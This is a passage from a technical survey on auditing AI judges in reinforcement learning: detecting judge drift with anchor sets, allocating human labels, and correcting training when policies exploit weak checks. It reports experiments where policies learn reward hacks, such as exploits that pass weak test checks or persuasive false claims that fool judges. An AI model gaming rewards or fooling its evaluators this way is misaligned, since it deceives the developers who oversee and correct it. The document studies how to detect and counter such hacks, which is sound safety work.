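People use "judge drift" for two different problems. *PromptOps* (2026) defines it as a fixed judge losing agreement with people because the outputs it evaluates have changed, which is the case discussed so far. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses it for a change in the judge itself, such as a provider silently replacing the model behind an API.

Li's method detects a changed judge with an anchor set, a fixed set of human-labelled items that the current judge re-scores from time to time. Because the items and labels stay the same, only a change in the judge can shift the average gap between its scores and the human labels.

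Li tested the method on a simulated stream of outputs from an AI product, with no policy being trained. A cheap judge scored every output, and a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about 30% of them. Two betting tests ran side by side. The first raised an alarm if quality, as measured by the strong judge, fell by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 on any rating criterion in any topic. For the second, the strong judge re-scored one of 200 anchors after every fifth output, and the test raised an alarm if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changed in either direction.

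With five criteria, two directions and a 10% false-alarm rate, the money in the anchor test must reach 2 × 5/0.1 = $100 to trigger an alarm. Li rescales each gap to lie between 0 and 1, so a 0.25 drop in the judge's scores becomes 0.125. If the judge started out matching people on average, the largest safe bet is λ = 2. Each anchor then multiplies the money by 1.25, and it passes $100 after 21 anchors. In Li's simulation of such a drop on the first dataset, the median delay was 120 outputs, or 24 anchors.

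Two alarms are necessary because a judge that becomes stricter gives new outputs lower scores even if the product has not become worse. Under Li's rule, the judge is taken to be at fault if the anchor alarm sounds before the quality alarm or within a set number of outputs after it, called the guard window. If only the quality alarm has sounded by the end of the window, the product is taken to be at fault. A longer window makes it slower to identify a fault in the product, but fewer changes in the judge are mistaken for drops in quality.

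The experiments used 1,498 chatbot responses from HelpSteer2 and 1,498 summaries from TL;DR. The anchors in both had real human ratings, and the strong judge was the standard of quality for everything else. Each simulated stream had 1,200 outputs, with any change starting at output 300. Li ran every condition 60 times.

When Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge, most average scores rose by 0.02 to 0.07. The anchor test detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 50 of 60 on TL;DR, with median delays of 498 and 555 outputs. With only 50 anchors and one re-score every 20 outputs, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. The method never attributed the change to the product, but this was an easy case because the quality alarm responds only to falling scores and the new judge was more lenient.

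A stricter scoring prompt was a fairer test of the two-alarm rule because it lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR. With a guard window of 50 outputs, the rule correctly identified the judge change in 91 of 120 HelpSteer2 runs. With a window of 300, it did so in 110 HelpSteer2 runs and all 120 TL;DR runs. In half of these runs, the product had also become worse, but the rule reports only the judge change, so the developer has to recalibrate the judge before learning anything about the product.

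Li also ran the usual alternative on the same anchor scores, repeating a rolling-window z-test at the 5% level after every new score. It raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of unchanged TL;DR streams, compared with 3% of each for the betting test. Page-Hinkley, an older change-detection method, also kept false alarms low after Li tuned it on unchanged streams, but it detected the new Gemini version in only 8% of HelpSteer2 runs.

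During training, a developer can avoid most of the delay by re-scoring the whole anchor set at once. At about 1,000 judged responses per step, re-scoring 200 anchors every ten steps adds 2% to the number of judge calls. If the judge runs on the developer's own machines with fixed weights and no random sampling, it should return almost exactly the same scores each time, so any real difference points to a changed prompt or software setting. The developer can detect a change by comparing the new scores with the old ones, and needs human labels only to tell whether the new scores are closer to people's or further away.

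### What a new judge version can change

The average gap on the anchors doesn't capture every change that matters. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three open-weight judges on several hundred machine-learning research proposals. Human reviewers had already assessed the proposals and identified their flaws. The results differed in kind as well as size:

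- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations, both on 48 anchors and on a wider pool of proposals.
- Gemma 4 was only 0.11 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the wider pool, which could be chance. But it was 0.80 stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third, so the average concealed large changes in opposite directions.
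- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote a different, specific explanation for each one, so a person reading a few of its verdicts might not have noticed.

A developer can recalibrate a judge that has become uniformly more lenient. If the judge now ranks outputs differently, no conversion of the old scores will reproduce the new ones, so the developer has to re-score the outputs or keep the old judge. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score is useless for training with GRPO, which learns only from score differences within a group of outputs.

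Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls on stratified anchors. It checks first for scores bunched on one value, then for changes in ranking larger than those between two passes by the same judge, and finally for a shift in the average score. They set the cutoffs after seeing some of their data, but the audit later gave a plausible diagnosis for two more pairs of judges.

The size of a shift on the anchors is at best a rough guide to the shift on the wider pool. Gemma's shift was 0.30 on the anchors but 0.11 on the pool, while the shift from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool. Anchors should also come from the same task as the training outputs, since the Mistral version that failed on proposals could still distinguish good code reviews from bad ones.

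### Why anchors cannot reveal an exploited judge

Re-scoring an anchor set won't reveal that a policy is exploiting an unchanged judge. In Wang's most extreme Qwen pairing, the judge's acceptance rate on the policy's test answers rose from 68% to essentially 100%, while accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. The judge's weights and prompt did not change, so it would have given anchors the same scores at step 150 as at step 0.

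Li's quality alarm would not have helped, because it triggers when the strong judge's scores fall, and a policy that exploits that judge raises them. Neither alarm would have gone off, so the verdict would have been that nothing had changed.

For training, the quality alarm therefore has to use human labels on current outputs, which means running the mean-residual test alongside the anchors. Together, the two tests narrow down the cause:

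| Anchor scores | Mean residual on current outputs | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | near zero | the judge's average is still right, though errors may cancel |
| unchanged | not zero | the policy or the prompts have moved to outputs that the judge gets wrong |
| changed | not zero | the judge has changed, and the policy may also be exploiting it |
| changed | near zero | the judge has changed, but its average on current outputs is still right |

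In the third case, the developer can recalibrate the new judge on the old calibration set, then apply that calibration to the current outputs that people have just labelled. If the mean residual is then close to zero, the change of judge explains the failure. If it isn't, the policy or the prompts have probably also changed, and the developer already has the labels needed to confirm it.

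## Which outputs should people label to measure the judge?

People should label a random sample of the policy's current outputs, plus extra outputs of the kinds the judge often gets wrong, if the developer can identify them. In a simulation that isolated the effect of choosing outputs, a good selection rule reduced the number of labels needed by only about 10%, and a plausible but poor rule did worse than random choice. Most experiments on this question use real human labels, but none measures a judge on the outputs of a policy in training.

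### Labelling by expected error

In active sampling, every output has a known chance of receiving a human label, and the chance is higher where the judge is more likely to be wrong. The labelled sample therefore contains too many of the judge's mistakes, which would make the judge look worse than it is. The developer corrects for this by weighting each label by the inverse of the output's chance of being labelled. If an output had a 10% chance, its label counts ten times, for itself and for nine similar outputs that nobody labelled.

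With these weights, the prediction-powered estimate becomes the average, over all N outputs, of

judge's prediction + (human label − judge's prediction)/π

where π is the output's labelling probability. The second term is zero for outputs without a label. Each correction appears with probability π and is divided by π, so on average it comes out at its full size, however bad the judge is.

Precision depends on how the probabilities are set. If σ is the standard deviation of the residuals for outputs of a given kind, the labels add a variance of

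(average of σ²/π)/N

For a fixed number of labels, this is smallest when π is proportional to σ, which survey statisticians call Neyman allocation.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 current outputs and can afford 400 labels. On 8,000 routine outputs the judge agrees with people about 96% of the time, and σ is 0.2. On the other 2,000 it does no better than a coin flip, and σ is 0.5. Random sampling gives every output a 4% chance. The best rule gives routine outputs 3.1% and hard ones 7.7%, or about 246 and 154 labels. The variances are

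random: (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.5²)/400 = 0.082/400

active: (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5)²/400 = 0.0676/400

The variance falls by 18%, so the 400 chosen labels are worth about 485 random ones.

The difference between 0.082 and 0.0676 is the variance of σ across outputs. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap equals this variance in general, as long as no sampling probability hits its upper or lower limit. Active sampling therefore helps only if the judge is much more reliable on some outputs than on others. In the earlier win-rate example, σ was 0.43 for outputs the judge marked as wins and 0.41 for those it marked as losses, so choosing outputs by verdict would save less than 0.1% of the labels.

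### When the judge is confidently wrong

In practice nobody knows σ, so the developer has to predict it from something like the judge's confidence. Suppose the policy has learned an exploit, and 200 of the 8,000 routine outputs now contain a persuasive false claim. The judge assigns a probability near 1 that people will prefer these outputs, but people never prefer them. Because the judge's confidence is so high, the rule gives each of them only a 0.5% chance of a label.

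On average, one of the 200 gets a label. In 37% of audits none does, and the estimate is then about 2 points too high, which the developer can't tell from the labels. Each one that does get a label counts 200 times and lowers the estimate by 2 points. The method is unbiased over many audits, but these errors don't average out for a developer who runs only one.

The table gives the number of random labels that would be as precise as 400 labels under each rule.

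| Labelling rule | Without the exploit | With the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 400 | 400 |
| Proportional to expected error | 485 | 179 |
| Average of the two probabilities | 466 | 387 |

Averaging the two probabilities keeps most of the gain and avoids most of the damage. Half of each output's probability then comes from random sampling, so its chance of being labeled can't fall below half the random rate, and the variance from the labels can at most double. However wrong the predictions of σ are, 400 labels give at least as much precision as 200 random ones.

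### Evidence that choosing outputs saves labels

Zrnic and Candès introduced this approach in 2024 as active statistical inference. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (Sfyraki and Wang, 2026) describes how the method trains a second model on the labels collected so far to predict the size of the error on each new item. The method sets labelling probabilities in proportion to the predicted error, then mixes them equally with random sampling for the reason just given.

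Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, adapted the method to language models that annotate text. They prompt the model for an answer and then for the probability that the answer is correct. A small predictor, retrained as human labels come in, converts this probability into an expected squared error. The square root of that error sets the probability that a human labels the text. In tests on the politeness of online requests, the stance of headlines on global warming, and political bias in the media, the method cut the number of human labels needed by more than 25% in each. But this saving is relative to using human labels alone, so part of it comes from using the model's answers, which would also be possible if the texts for human labelling were chosen at random.

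The largest gains come from OPAL. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) introduces the method because active inference can be brittle when the uncertainty scores are noisy. OPAL fits a smooth curve from score to labelling probability, choosing the curve with the lowest estimated variance, rather than making the probability proportional to the score. Outputs with similar scores therefore get similar probabilities, so one bad score has less influence.

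One test used chest X-rays to compare how common enlarged hearts were in patients above and below 40. OPAL's labels were as informative as nearly three times as many random labels used without predictions. In a harder case, breast cancer subtypes in 746 tissue images, the proportional rule gained almost nothing over the labels alone, even though it was already half random. OPAL still improved on the labels alone, mainly with larger budgets.

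These figures probably overstate what a re-audit would gain. Ma and Candès were estimating odds ratios between two groups of very unequal size, so their results depended heavily on how many labels each group received. Changing how labels are distributed helps less when an audit only estimates the judge's average error.

Gao and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a re-audit. They estimated how often one AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with human votes on 10,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons. Three cheaper judges scored every comparison, and a model trained on the votes seen so far used those scores to predict how uncertain the next vote was. A comparison's chance of being labelled rose with that uncertainty but never fell below a fixed minimum. Like the betting tests described earlier, the resulting interval for the agreement rate stays valid however often the developer checks it.

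Agreement was about 62%. The method Gao and colleagues propose needed about 870 human votes to narrow the interval to 10 points, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method, which also chooses its items actively. Most of those votes are needed to keep the interval valid whenever the developer looks at it. A developer who looked only once would get a 10-point interval from about 360 votes on randomly chosen items, using the ordinary formula and no judge.

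Their simulation compared ways of choosing outputs while keeping the estimator the same. The learned rule needed 10.4% fewer labels than random choice to reach a 6-point interval, and a rule given the true σ did hardly better than the learned one. Choosing outputs on which the judges were undecided on average was no better than random choice. The estimator mattered more, since under random labelling their way of combining the judges' scores needed 36% fewer labels than plain prediction-powered inference to reach a 7-point interval.

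### Evidence that random choice does as well

Sfyraki and Wang started from an odd result. When they reran Zrnic and Candès's code on a post-election survey and changed the sampling mix from half random to fully random, the confidence intervals became slightly narrower.

They then proved a result that is easy to overstate. It applies under these conditions:

- The items come one at a time from a fixed distribution.
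- The labelling probability for each item may depend on earlier items and labels, but not on the item itself.
- The probability can't exceed a cap, which the developer sets to the share of items the budget allows.
- An online learning algorithm sets the probability, using an estimate of the squared prediction error that is bounded and correct to within constant factors.

The probability then converges to the cap, which amounts to random sampling at a constant rate. This happens because the variance term that the algorithm controls is the squared error divided by the labelling probability, so a higher probability is always better, and there is no reason to save a label for a later output when the current one is unseen. The proof doesn't cover rules that use the current output to decide whether to label it, which include every rule in the previous section.

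Sfyraki and Wang's experiments cast doubt on active sampling. They compared their rule, which soon settles at a constant rate, with Zrnic and Candès's half-and-half rule, whose rate varies by item, on politeness ratings, wine reviews, the election survey and one synthetic dataset. The intervals were about equally wide, and the constant rate gave slightly narrower ones on two of the four datasets. Both rules beat random sampling combined with a predictor that was never retrained. Retraining the predictor on the new labels therefore seems to have helped more than choosing which items to label.

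Gligorić and colleagues used the politeness data to estimate the effect of hedging words on politeness, while Sfyraki and Wang used it to estimate the average rating. The two teams also predicted errors from different signals, so their results conflict less directly than they seem to.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of choosing items much more broadly, on 37 annotation tasks from social science. One chose items at random, one chose the items on which the language model was least confident, and one used Gligorić and colleagues' active rule with 10% random sampling mixed in. Combining these with different ways of using the labels and choosing the model gave 21 techniques for avoiding false conclusions.

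The low-confidence rule selects a fixed number of the lowest-confidence items, so every other item has no chance of being labeled, and weighting can't correct for that. The study's main findings are about how to use the labels. With 100 human labels alone, about 10% of tests for nonexistent effects gave false positives, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers pooled human and model labels without correction. Statistical corrections reduced false positives to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

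Another negative result is less relevant than it looks because the labels were used to train a classifier, not to measure one. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. They compared four rules for choosing the next 50 comments to label, over ten rounds, and none reliably beat random choice. A language model had also already narrowed 278,000 comments to the 26,000 about immigration, which left less room for a rule to improve on random choice.

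Their finding about confidence matters more for audits. When classifiers were trained on human labels, 2% to 14% of their errors had confidence above 90%. When they were trained on a language model's labels, the share was 11% to 30% with one model and 21% to 39% with another. Many AI judges, including those that Liu and colleagues trained, learn from a stronger model's verdicts. If these judges behave the same way, a rule that selects low-confidence outputs will miss more of their mistakes.

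These results suggest that the benefit of active sampling depends on how well it predicts the judge's errors. A developer can check this without collecting new labels by sorting the labels from the last audit by predicted error and comparing the size of the actual residuals in the top and bottom halves. If they are about equally large, random sampling will do just as well.

### Outputs that people disagree about

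A judge can look uncertain about an output because it lacks information about people's opinions, or because people disagree. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates the two. The method treats the judge's prediction as equivalent to some number of human labels, then adds the real labels. The higher this total is for an output, the less there is left to learn about it.

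Suppose the judge's prediction is as informative as five labels, about what Lail found on one dataset, and the judge predicts an even split on two outputs. Nobody has labelled the first, while ten people have labelled the second and split five to five. The next person's verdict is equally unpredictable for both. But the share of people who would prefer the output is uncertain by about 20 points (one standard deviation) for the first and 12.5 for the second, so we would learn more from another label on the first.

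Lail tested this on ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The method started with between zero and ten of those labels per pair and chose a tenth of the pairs for further labelling. Choosing by the judge's ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well, because the judge was about equally reliable on all of them. In a re-audit, every fresh output starts with no human labels, so the part of the method that worked on ChaosNLI, favouring pairs with few labels, could not distinguish between outputs.

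In a second experiment, the judge's stated confidence did not track its accuracy. gpt-5.6-terra predicted rolls of loaded three-sided dice from written descriptions. Its confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the bias and 0.4 when it contained a weak hint, although the predictions were about equally wrong in both cases.

Whether outputs that people disagree about deserve extra labels depends on what the audit is for. If the aim is to find where the judge is wrong, extra labels on them are a poor use of money, because a judge that predicts an even split is correct when people are evenly split. They do deserve extra labels when the aim is to estimate an average, because a single person's verdict on them is very noisy and a higher labelling probability gives each verdict a smaller weight. The σ in the Neyman rule therefore includes real disagreement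 between people as well as error in the judge's predictions.

### Errors that judges share

Running a second judge and sending people the outputs on which the two disagree finds hard cases, but it is a bad way to measure an average. In a simulation by Gao and colleagues, choosing outputs by the disagreement among three judges did much worse than choosing at random.

The bigger problem is that disagreement can't reveal a mistake that both judges make. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 10% of outputs and make the same mistake on 4%. They disagree on 12%, and checking those outputs would uncover 60% of the first judge's errors. The policy then trains against the first judge and learns a trick that fools both, raising the shared errors from 4% to 20%. The first judge is now wrong on 26% of outputs, but the judges still disagree on only 12%, and checking those would uncover less than a quarter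 of the first judge's errors.

Training can easily push errors in this direction, as it did with the refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Adding the second judge to the reward may make the remaining errors harder to find, because an output that only one judge overrates then gets a lower reward than one that both overrate.

Gao and colleagues also simulated judges with shared faults. In one test they raised the correlation between the judges' errors from 0.16 to 0.82, and in another they made all three judges misread about 8% of items in the same way. The intervals kept their stated coverage, and the method still needed fewer labels than the alternatives. It remains valid even when the judges are wrong, because the labelling probabilities are known and kept above a minimum.

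The items in that simulation came from a fixed distribution, so the method could learn from early labels where the judges failed and send more labels there. A training run lacks this advantage because the policy keeps changing. If the policy has learned a new exploit since the last audit, that audit's labels contain no examples of it, and a rule fitted to them may well classify the exploit as routine. Outputs that use the exploit would then get the lowest probability of being labeled that the developer allows.

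### Keeping part of the sample random

Some of the labels must always go to outputs chosen at random from everything the policy currently produces, because random choice is the only rule whose chance of finding an error doesn't depend on somebody having predicted it. To have a 95% chance of including at least one output of a given type, an audit needs a number of random labels equal to about 3 divided by that type's share of outputs. That means 150 labels for a type that makes up 2% of outputs, and 300 for one that makes up 1%.

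Half of the budget is a reasonable minimum for randomly chosen outputs, though the evidence doesn't establish an exact figure. When Gao and colleagues isolated the effect of how outputs are chosen for estimating an average, their rule saved only about 10% over random choice, and in the worked example a half-random sample kept most of the benefit. After a large change in the policy or the prompts, choosing the whole sample at random is safer because the developer no longer knows where the judge fails.

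It also helps to draw the random half separately and record which outputs are in it. The developer can then use those labels without weights for the mean-residual test, or for a question that nobody thought of before the audit. Somebody should also read the outputs in the random half. In the earlier example, about four of 200 random outputs would show the exploit. A 2-point error in the average is far too small to detect with 200 labels, but a person who reads four high-scoring answers with the same kind of false claim may well notice the pattern.

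## Which outputs should people label to correct the training?

To correct the training, people should label responses that the judge rewarded on prompts where it rewarded few others. An undeserved reward affects the next update most in these cases, so correcting it helps most. In the main experiment on this question, checking such responses first nearly eliminated an exploit within about ten training steps, while checking in random order did not. A test suite did the checking instead of people, so the result shows where labels are most useful, but not whether people could supply them in time.

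### How hard an undeserved reward pushes

GRPO, described earlier, is the best-known form of group-relative training. A response's advantage is the number of standard deviations by which its reward exceeds its group's average. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, roughly in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose the policy answers a prompt eight times, and a check scores each response 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If one response passes, the average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the passing response has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.354 = 2.47. If seven pass, the standard deviation is the same but the average is 0.875, so each passing response has an advantage of only 0.35.

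| Passes in a group of eight | Advantage of each pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0 |

If all of these passes are undeserved, the seven in one group get the same total push as the single one in another (about 0.35 each, or 2.47 in total), but finding them takes seven labels instead of one. The larger push per pass when passes are rare is also why accepted non-answers gained so much more on hard problems in Lyu and colleagues' experiment.

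The best outputs to label for correcting the training can be the opposite of the best ones for measuring a judge. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop the exploit, and they did best by starting with the groups that had the fewest passes. They also describe a method by Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman that estimates what the training signal would have been if a strong check had covered every response. That method favors groups with many passes, because checking them makes the estimate more precise.

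### Checking low-pass groups first

Li and colleagues gave each policy a weak check that it could pass without solving the problem, by interfering with what the check tested. A strong check could tell real solutions from exploits, but they ran it on only a limited share of the responses that passed the weak check. In one environment, a 4-billion-parameter policy solved LeetCode programming problems, and the strong check was each problem's real test suite. In the other, Countdown-Code, a 3-billion-parameter policy wrote code for arithmetic puzzles, and the strong check verified the arithmetic. Each run lasted 40 steps and began with a policy that already used exploits in about a quarter of its responses.

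The budget at each step was 33% of the passes in LeetCode and 28% in Countdown-Code. The main comparison was between three ways of spending it:

- low-pass first, which checks every pass in the group with the fewest passes, then moves to the group with the next fewest until the budget runs out
- random order, which also checks whole groups but takes them in random order
- random passes, which checks individual passes at random

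The LeetCode results cover three runs for each rule and one run without checks.

| Rule | Exploits in the last ten steps | Strong checks used |
|---|---|---|
| Low-pass first | 0% to 0.2% | 1,314 to 1,385 |
| Random order | 36% to 52% | 2,451 to 2,714 |
| Random passes | 46% to 56% | about 2,650 on average |
| No checks | 53% | 0 |

Low-pass first brought exploitation close to zero in about ten steps in every run. It needed about half as many checks because the budget was a share of the passes, and there were fewer passes once the exploits had gone. In the first five steps, while the policies were still similar, 55% to 63% of its checks caught an exploit, compared with 44% to 46% for random order.

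On new LeetCode problems, policies trained with random order used exploits successfully in 49% to 62% of responses, compared with at most 0.3% for low-pass first. By the end of training with random order, 84% to 95% of responses contained the exploit, including most of those that would have passed without it. But the two rules produced about the same share of correct answers, so a developer who tracked only the number of problems solved would not have noticed the difference.

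Random order also failed in its only run in Countdown-Code. Late in training, 50% of responses were exploits, compared with 0.08% for low-pass first, and the policy's solve rate on new problems was 5.3 points lower.

Low-pass first still needs a large enough budget. With 10% of LeetCode passes checked, exploitation ended at 40% and 45% in two runs. With 20% checked, it ended below 0.3% in both. Below some threshold, the corrections are too small to outweigh the reward that unchecked exploits receive, so an audit half the required size may achieve almost nothing.

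Li and colleagues could usually predict which side of the threshold a run would fall on by adding up the advantages that exploits would still have after the checks, using about 1,000 prompts and the initial policy. A negative total meant the update should push against exploits. The sign of the total gave the right prediction in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded a prediction in advance. But the calculation needs a strong check of every pass in the sample. One sample in Countdown-Code had 5,250 passes, nearly four times as many as low-pass first checked in a whole run, so this forecast would be very expensive with human labels.

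### A caught exploit needs a penalty

One correction is to give a caught exploit the same reward as a failed response. If the exploit was the only pass in its group, all eight responses then have a reward and an advantage of 0, so the update neither encourages nor discourages the exploit.

Li and colleagues instead set a caught exploit's reward as far below the reward for failing as the reward for passing is above it. In the example, the exploit's reward becomes −1, which changes its advantage from +2.47 to −2.47. In LeetCode, where a pass earned 3.5 and a failure 0.5, a caught exploit received −2.5.

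Without this penalty, the choice of which groups to check made no useful difference. Li and colleagues checked the eight groups with the lowest pass rates at each step and treated caught exploits as failures. Late in training, exploitation was 46%, compared with 42% when they checked eight random groups. With the penalty, checking the eight groups with the lowest pass rates reduced exploitation to 0.04%. Even when they checked every output that passed, treating exploits as failures left exploitation at 1% to 21% in three runs, while the penalty eliminated it in all three.

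### Why unbiased corrections trained worse

Inverse-probability weighting, which keeps an audit's estimate unbiased, can also be used to correct rewards in training. If each pass has a 28% chance of being checked, the developer can divide the correction for a caught exploit by 0.28 to account for the exploits that nobody checked. In Countdown-Code, the ordinary penalty lowers an exploit's reward by 2 points, from 1.2 to −0.8, while the weighted penalty lowers it by about 7.1 points, to −5.9. Averaged over many repetitions, the rewards are the same as if the strong check had covered every pass.

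Li and colleagues tested these weighted penalties and the correction by Sakib and coauthors, which checks whole groups at random and scales up the change in their advantages. In Countdown-Code, both reduced exploitation to about 2% or less. But over three runs, the solve rate on new problems was 6 to 12 points lower with weighted penalties than with low-pass first, and 8 to 12 points lower with the group correction.

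The full audit that both corrections imitate did not have this problem. Policies trained with it came within about 2 points of low-pass first on new problems, although low-pass first used only 28% as many checks. The loss must therefore come from the randomness of the corrections and how they distribute checks. At any step, one exploit gets a very large penalty while a similar one gets a reward. When Li and colleagues made checks more likely for low-pass groups under the group correction, they recovered 6.8 points in the one run they tried.

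They have not identified which part of the randomness causes the loss, which they found only in Countdown-Code. In LeetCode, the group correction did about as well as low-pass first. This is only weak evidence that the noise was harmless there, because accuracy barely changed even when exploitation was widespread.

Low-pass first reduces noise but adds bias, so a developer can't reuse its labels to measure the judge. Early in the LeetCode runs, a developer using those labels would have estimated that around 58% of passes were exploits, compared with about 45% in randomly chosen groups. Weighting can't correct this bias if groups with many passes have no chance of being checked, so measuring the judge still requires a separate random sample.

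### Other ways to find labels that change the update

A more direct approach is to estimate how much a label would change the group's advantages. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained policies on mathematics problems using each group's most common answer as a stand-in for the correct one. They calculated the advantages once with the stand-in and once with the true answer, and measured a label's value by the distance between the two sets. An answer key supplied the true answers for 20% of the problems.

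Choosing problems by the true distance gave an 8-billion-parameter policy an average score of 39.5% on six benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for choosing the problems with the most varied answers and 35.5% for choosing at random. With a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, all three rules led to scores between 22.5% and 22.9%, slightly below the score from training with no true answers.

The true distance is unknown before labelling, so the researchers' practical method, CARE, predicts it from the policy's responses. CARE scored 43.6% with the larger policy and 25.7% with the smaller one, close to the 44.6% and 26.7% from training with true answers for every problem. It beat choosing by the true distance because it also leaves out unlabelled problems whose stand-in answer looks unreliable. Discarding doubtful rewards may therefore help as much as choosing the right ones to check, and it needs no extra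 labels.

Li and colleagues also tried choosing groups by the true distance in Countdown-Code. This worked as well as low-pass first but took 648 checks instead of 1,403, mainly because it skipped groups with nothing to correct. The rule can't be used in practice because it needs the labels in advance, but it gives an idea of how many checks better prediction could save.

Difficult prompts also seem to be the best use of labels when no judge is involved. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) found that GRPO training on the 10% of examples the original model failed most often improved performance by up to 47%, while training on easy examples improved it by 3% to 15%.

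Random checks can be enough if the exploit is simple. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy to replace digits according to given rules, using a weak check that looked only at the last two digits. After ordinary GRPO, 99.4% of test answers passed the weak check but only 2.2% were correct. They then added a separate correction to each update, which makes exploits found by a strong check less probable without slowing the growth in passes. When the strong check was applied to a random quarter of the answers the weak check accepted, 95.2% of test answers were correct.

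An adapted version of this correction failed in Countdown-Code, where exploitation rose to 65%. Li and colleagues adapted it because the original caused the policy to collapse within one step, so this was not a clean test of the method. Moya and colleagues prove more generally that no analysis of the prompts, responses and scores from training can reliably show whether a judge has accepted wrong answers, because the records would look the same if all the accepted answers were right.

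### If people supply the labels

The biggest obstacle is time. Li and colleagues' 40-step runs took about two hours, and the strong check returned its verdicts before each update. To match low-pass first in LeetCode, people would have had to supply about 1,350 labels in those two hours, or 11 per minute. If the labels arrive a day later, the policy has already learned from the undeserved rewards. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a policy that can learn from each batch of 64 preferences before the next, but even there a simulator of human feedback supplies the preferences.

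People also make mistakes, but Li and colleagues assumed that their strong check was reliable. Suppose the only pass in a group of eight is a real solution, and a person mistakes it for an exploit. The penalty changes the solution's advantage from +2.47 to −2.47, so the policy learns to avoid what may be its only success on a hard problem. Labelling errors are therefore most harmful in the groups that the low-pass-first rule selects. A developer could ask for a second opinion before applying a penalty, but this would require more labels and take longer.

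Nobody has tested whether labeling low-pass groups first would catch a new exploit while it is still rare, or whether exploits would return after the 40 steps. In these experiments, about half of the early labels went to exploits. If an exploit appeared in only 1% of responses, most labels in low-pass groups would go to real solutions.

Many AI judges give ratings instead of a pass or fail. For these judges, the closest equivalent would be to label the responses with the highest advantages, meaning those the judge rated far above the rest of their group. This follows from how GRPO works, but the experiments did not test it.

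### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A stronger AI judge avoids the delay, and developers can reserve it for cases where the usual judge is unsure. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained to compare pairs of responses. The model's uncertainty estimate is higher for pairs less like its training data. The researchers sent the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1 and used its verdicts immediately in the next update.

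On RM-Bench, a difficult set of comparisons, the reward model alone was 68.0% accurate. Sending 44% of the comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 81.9% when the researchers chose them by uncertainty, and to 77.1% when they chose at random.

The gains in policy training were much smaller. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, the policy's win rate was 28.1% with the reward model alone. It was 29.8% when the most uncertain comparisons, about 18% of the total, were sent to DeepSeek-R1, and 28.5% when a similar share was chosen at random. Sending a random 6% gave 26.5%, lower than sending none, so differences of one or two points may be noise. The researchers suggest sending uncertain pairs to people as a next step but did not try it.

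This method can catch an exploit that is unfamiliar to the reward model. It is less likely to catch the fluent wrong solutions that fooled the judges in Wang's experiments, because those had no odd surface features.

### Dividing labels between people and AI

Other methods select which comparisons in a fixed dataset people should label, and AI labels the rest. These methods are meant to improve the dataset before policy training, so they don't account for how much a wrong label would change a particular update.

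Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for mistakes in AI labels by fitting a reward model to them. Where the reward model strongly disagrees with a label, the method reverses the label automatically. People then label the next most doubtful pairs, and the process repeats. On two preference datasets, this matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human labels. The researchers also trained policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from labelled pairs without a separate reward model. These policies did better than ones trained entirely on human labels. However, the method will miss mistakes that the AI labeller makes consistently, because the reward model will learn them too.

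Miranda and colleagues (2025) introduced a hybrid-preference method that optimizes the reward model instead of the accuracy of individual labels. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as predicting how well a reward model would perform after training on different mixtures of human and AI labels, then choosing the mixture with the best predicted performance. Miranda and colleagues tested the resulting reward models directly and by using them to pick the best of several responses, but did not test whether the gains carry over to policy training.

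Ding and colleagues ask whose preferences the human labels should correct. AI labels may be accurate for most people but poor for some, and a method that maximizes average accuracy can leave those people badly represented. Their method therefore gives each person a score, which is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that represent their preferences. The value of another human label is approximately proportional to

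expected reduction in error × priority × (current score + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

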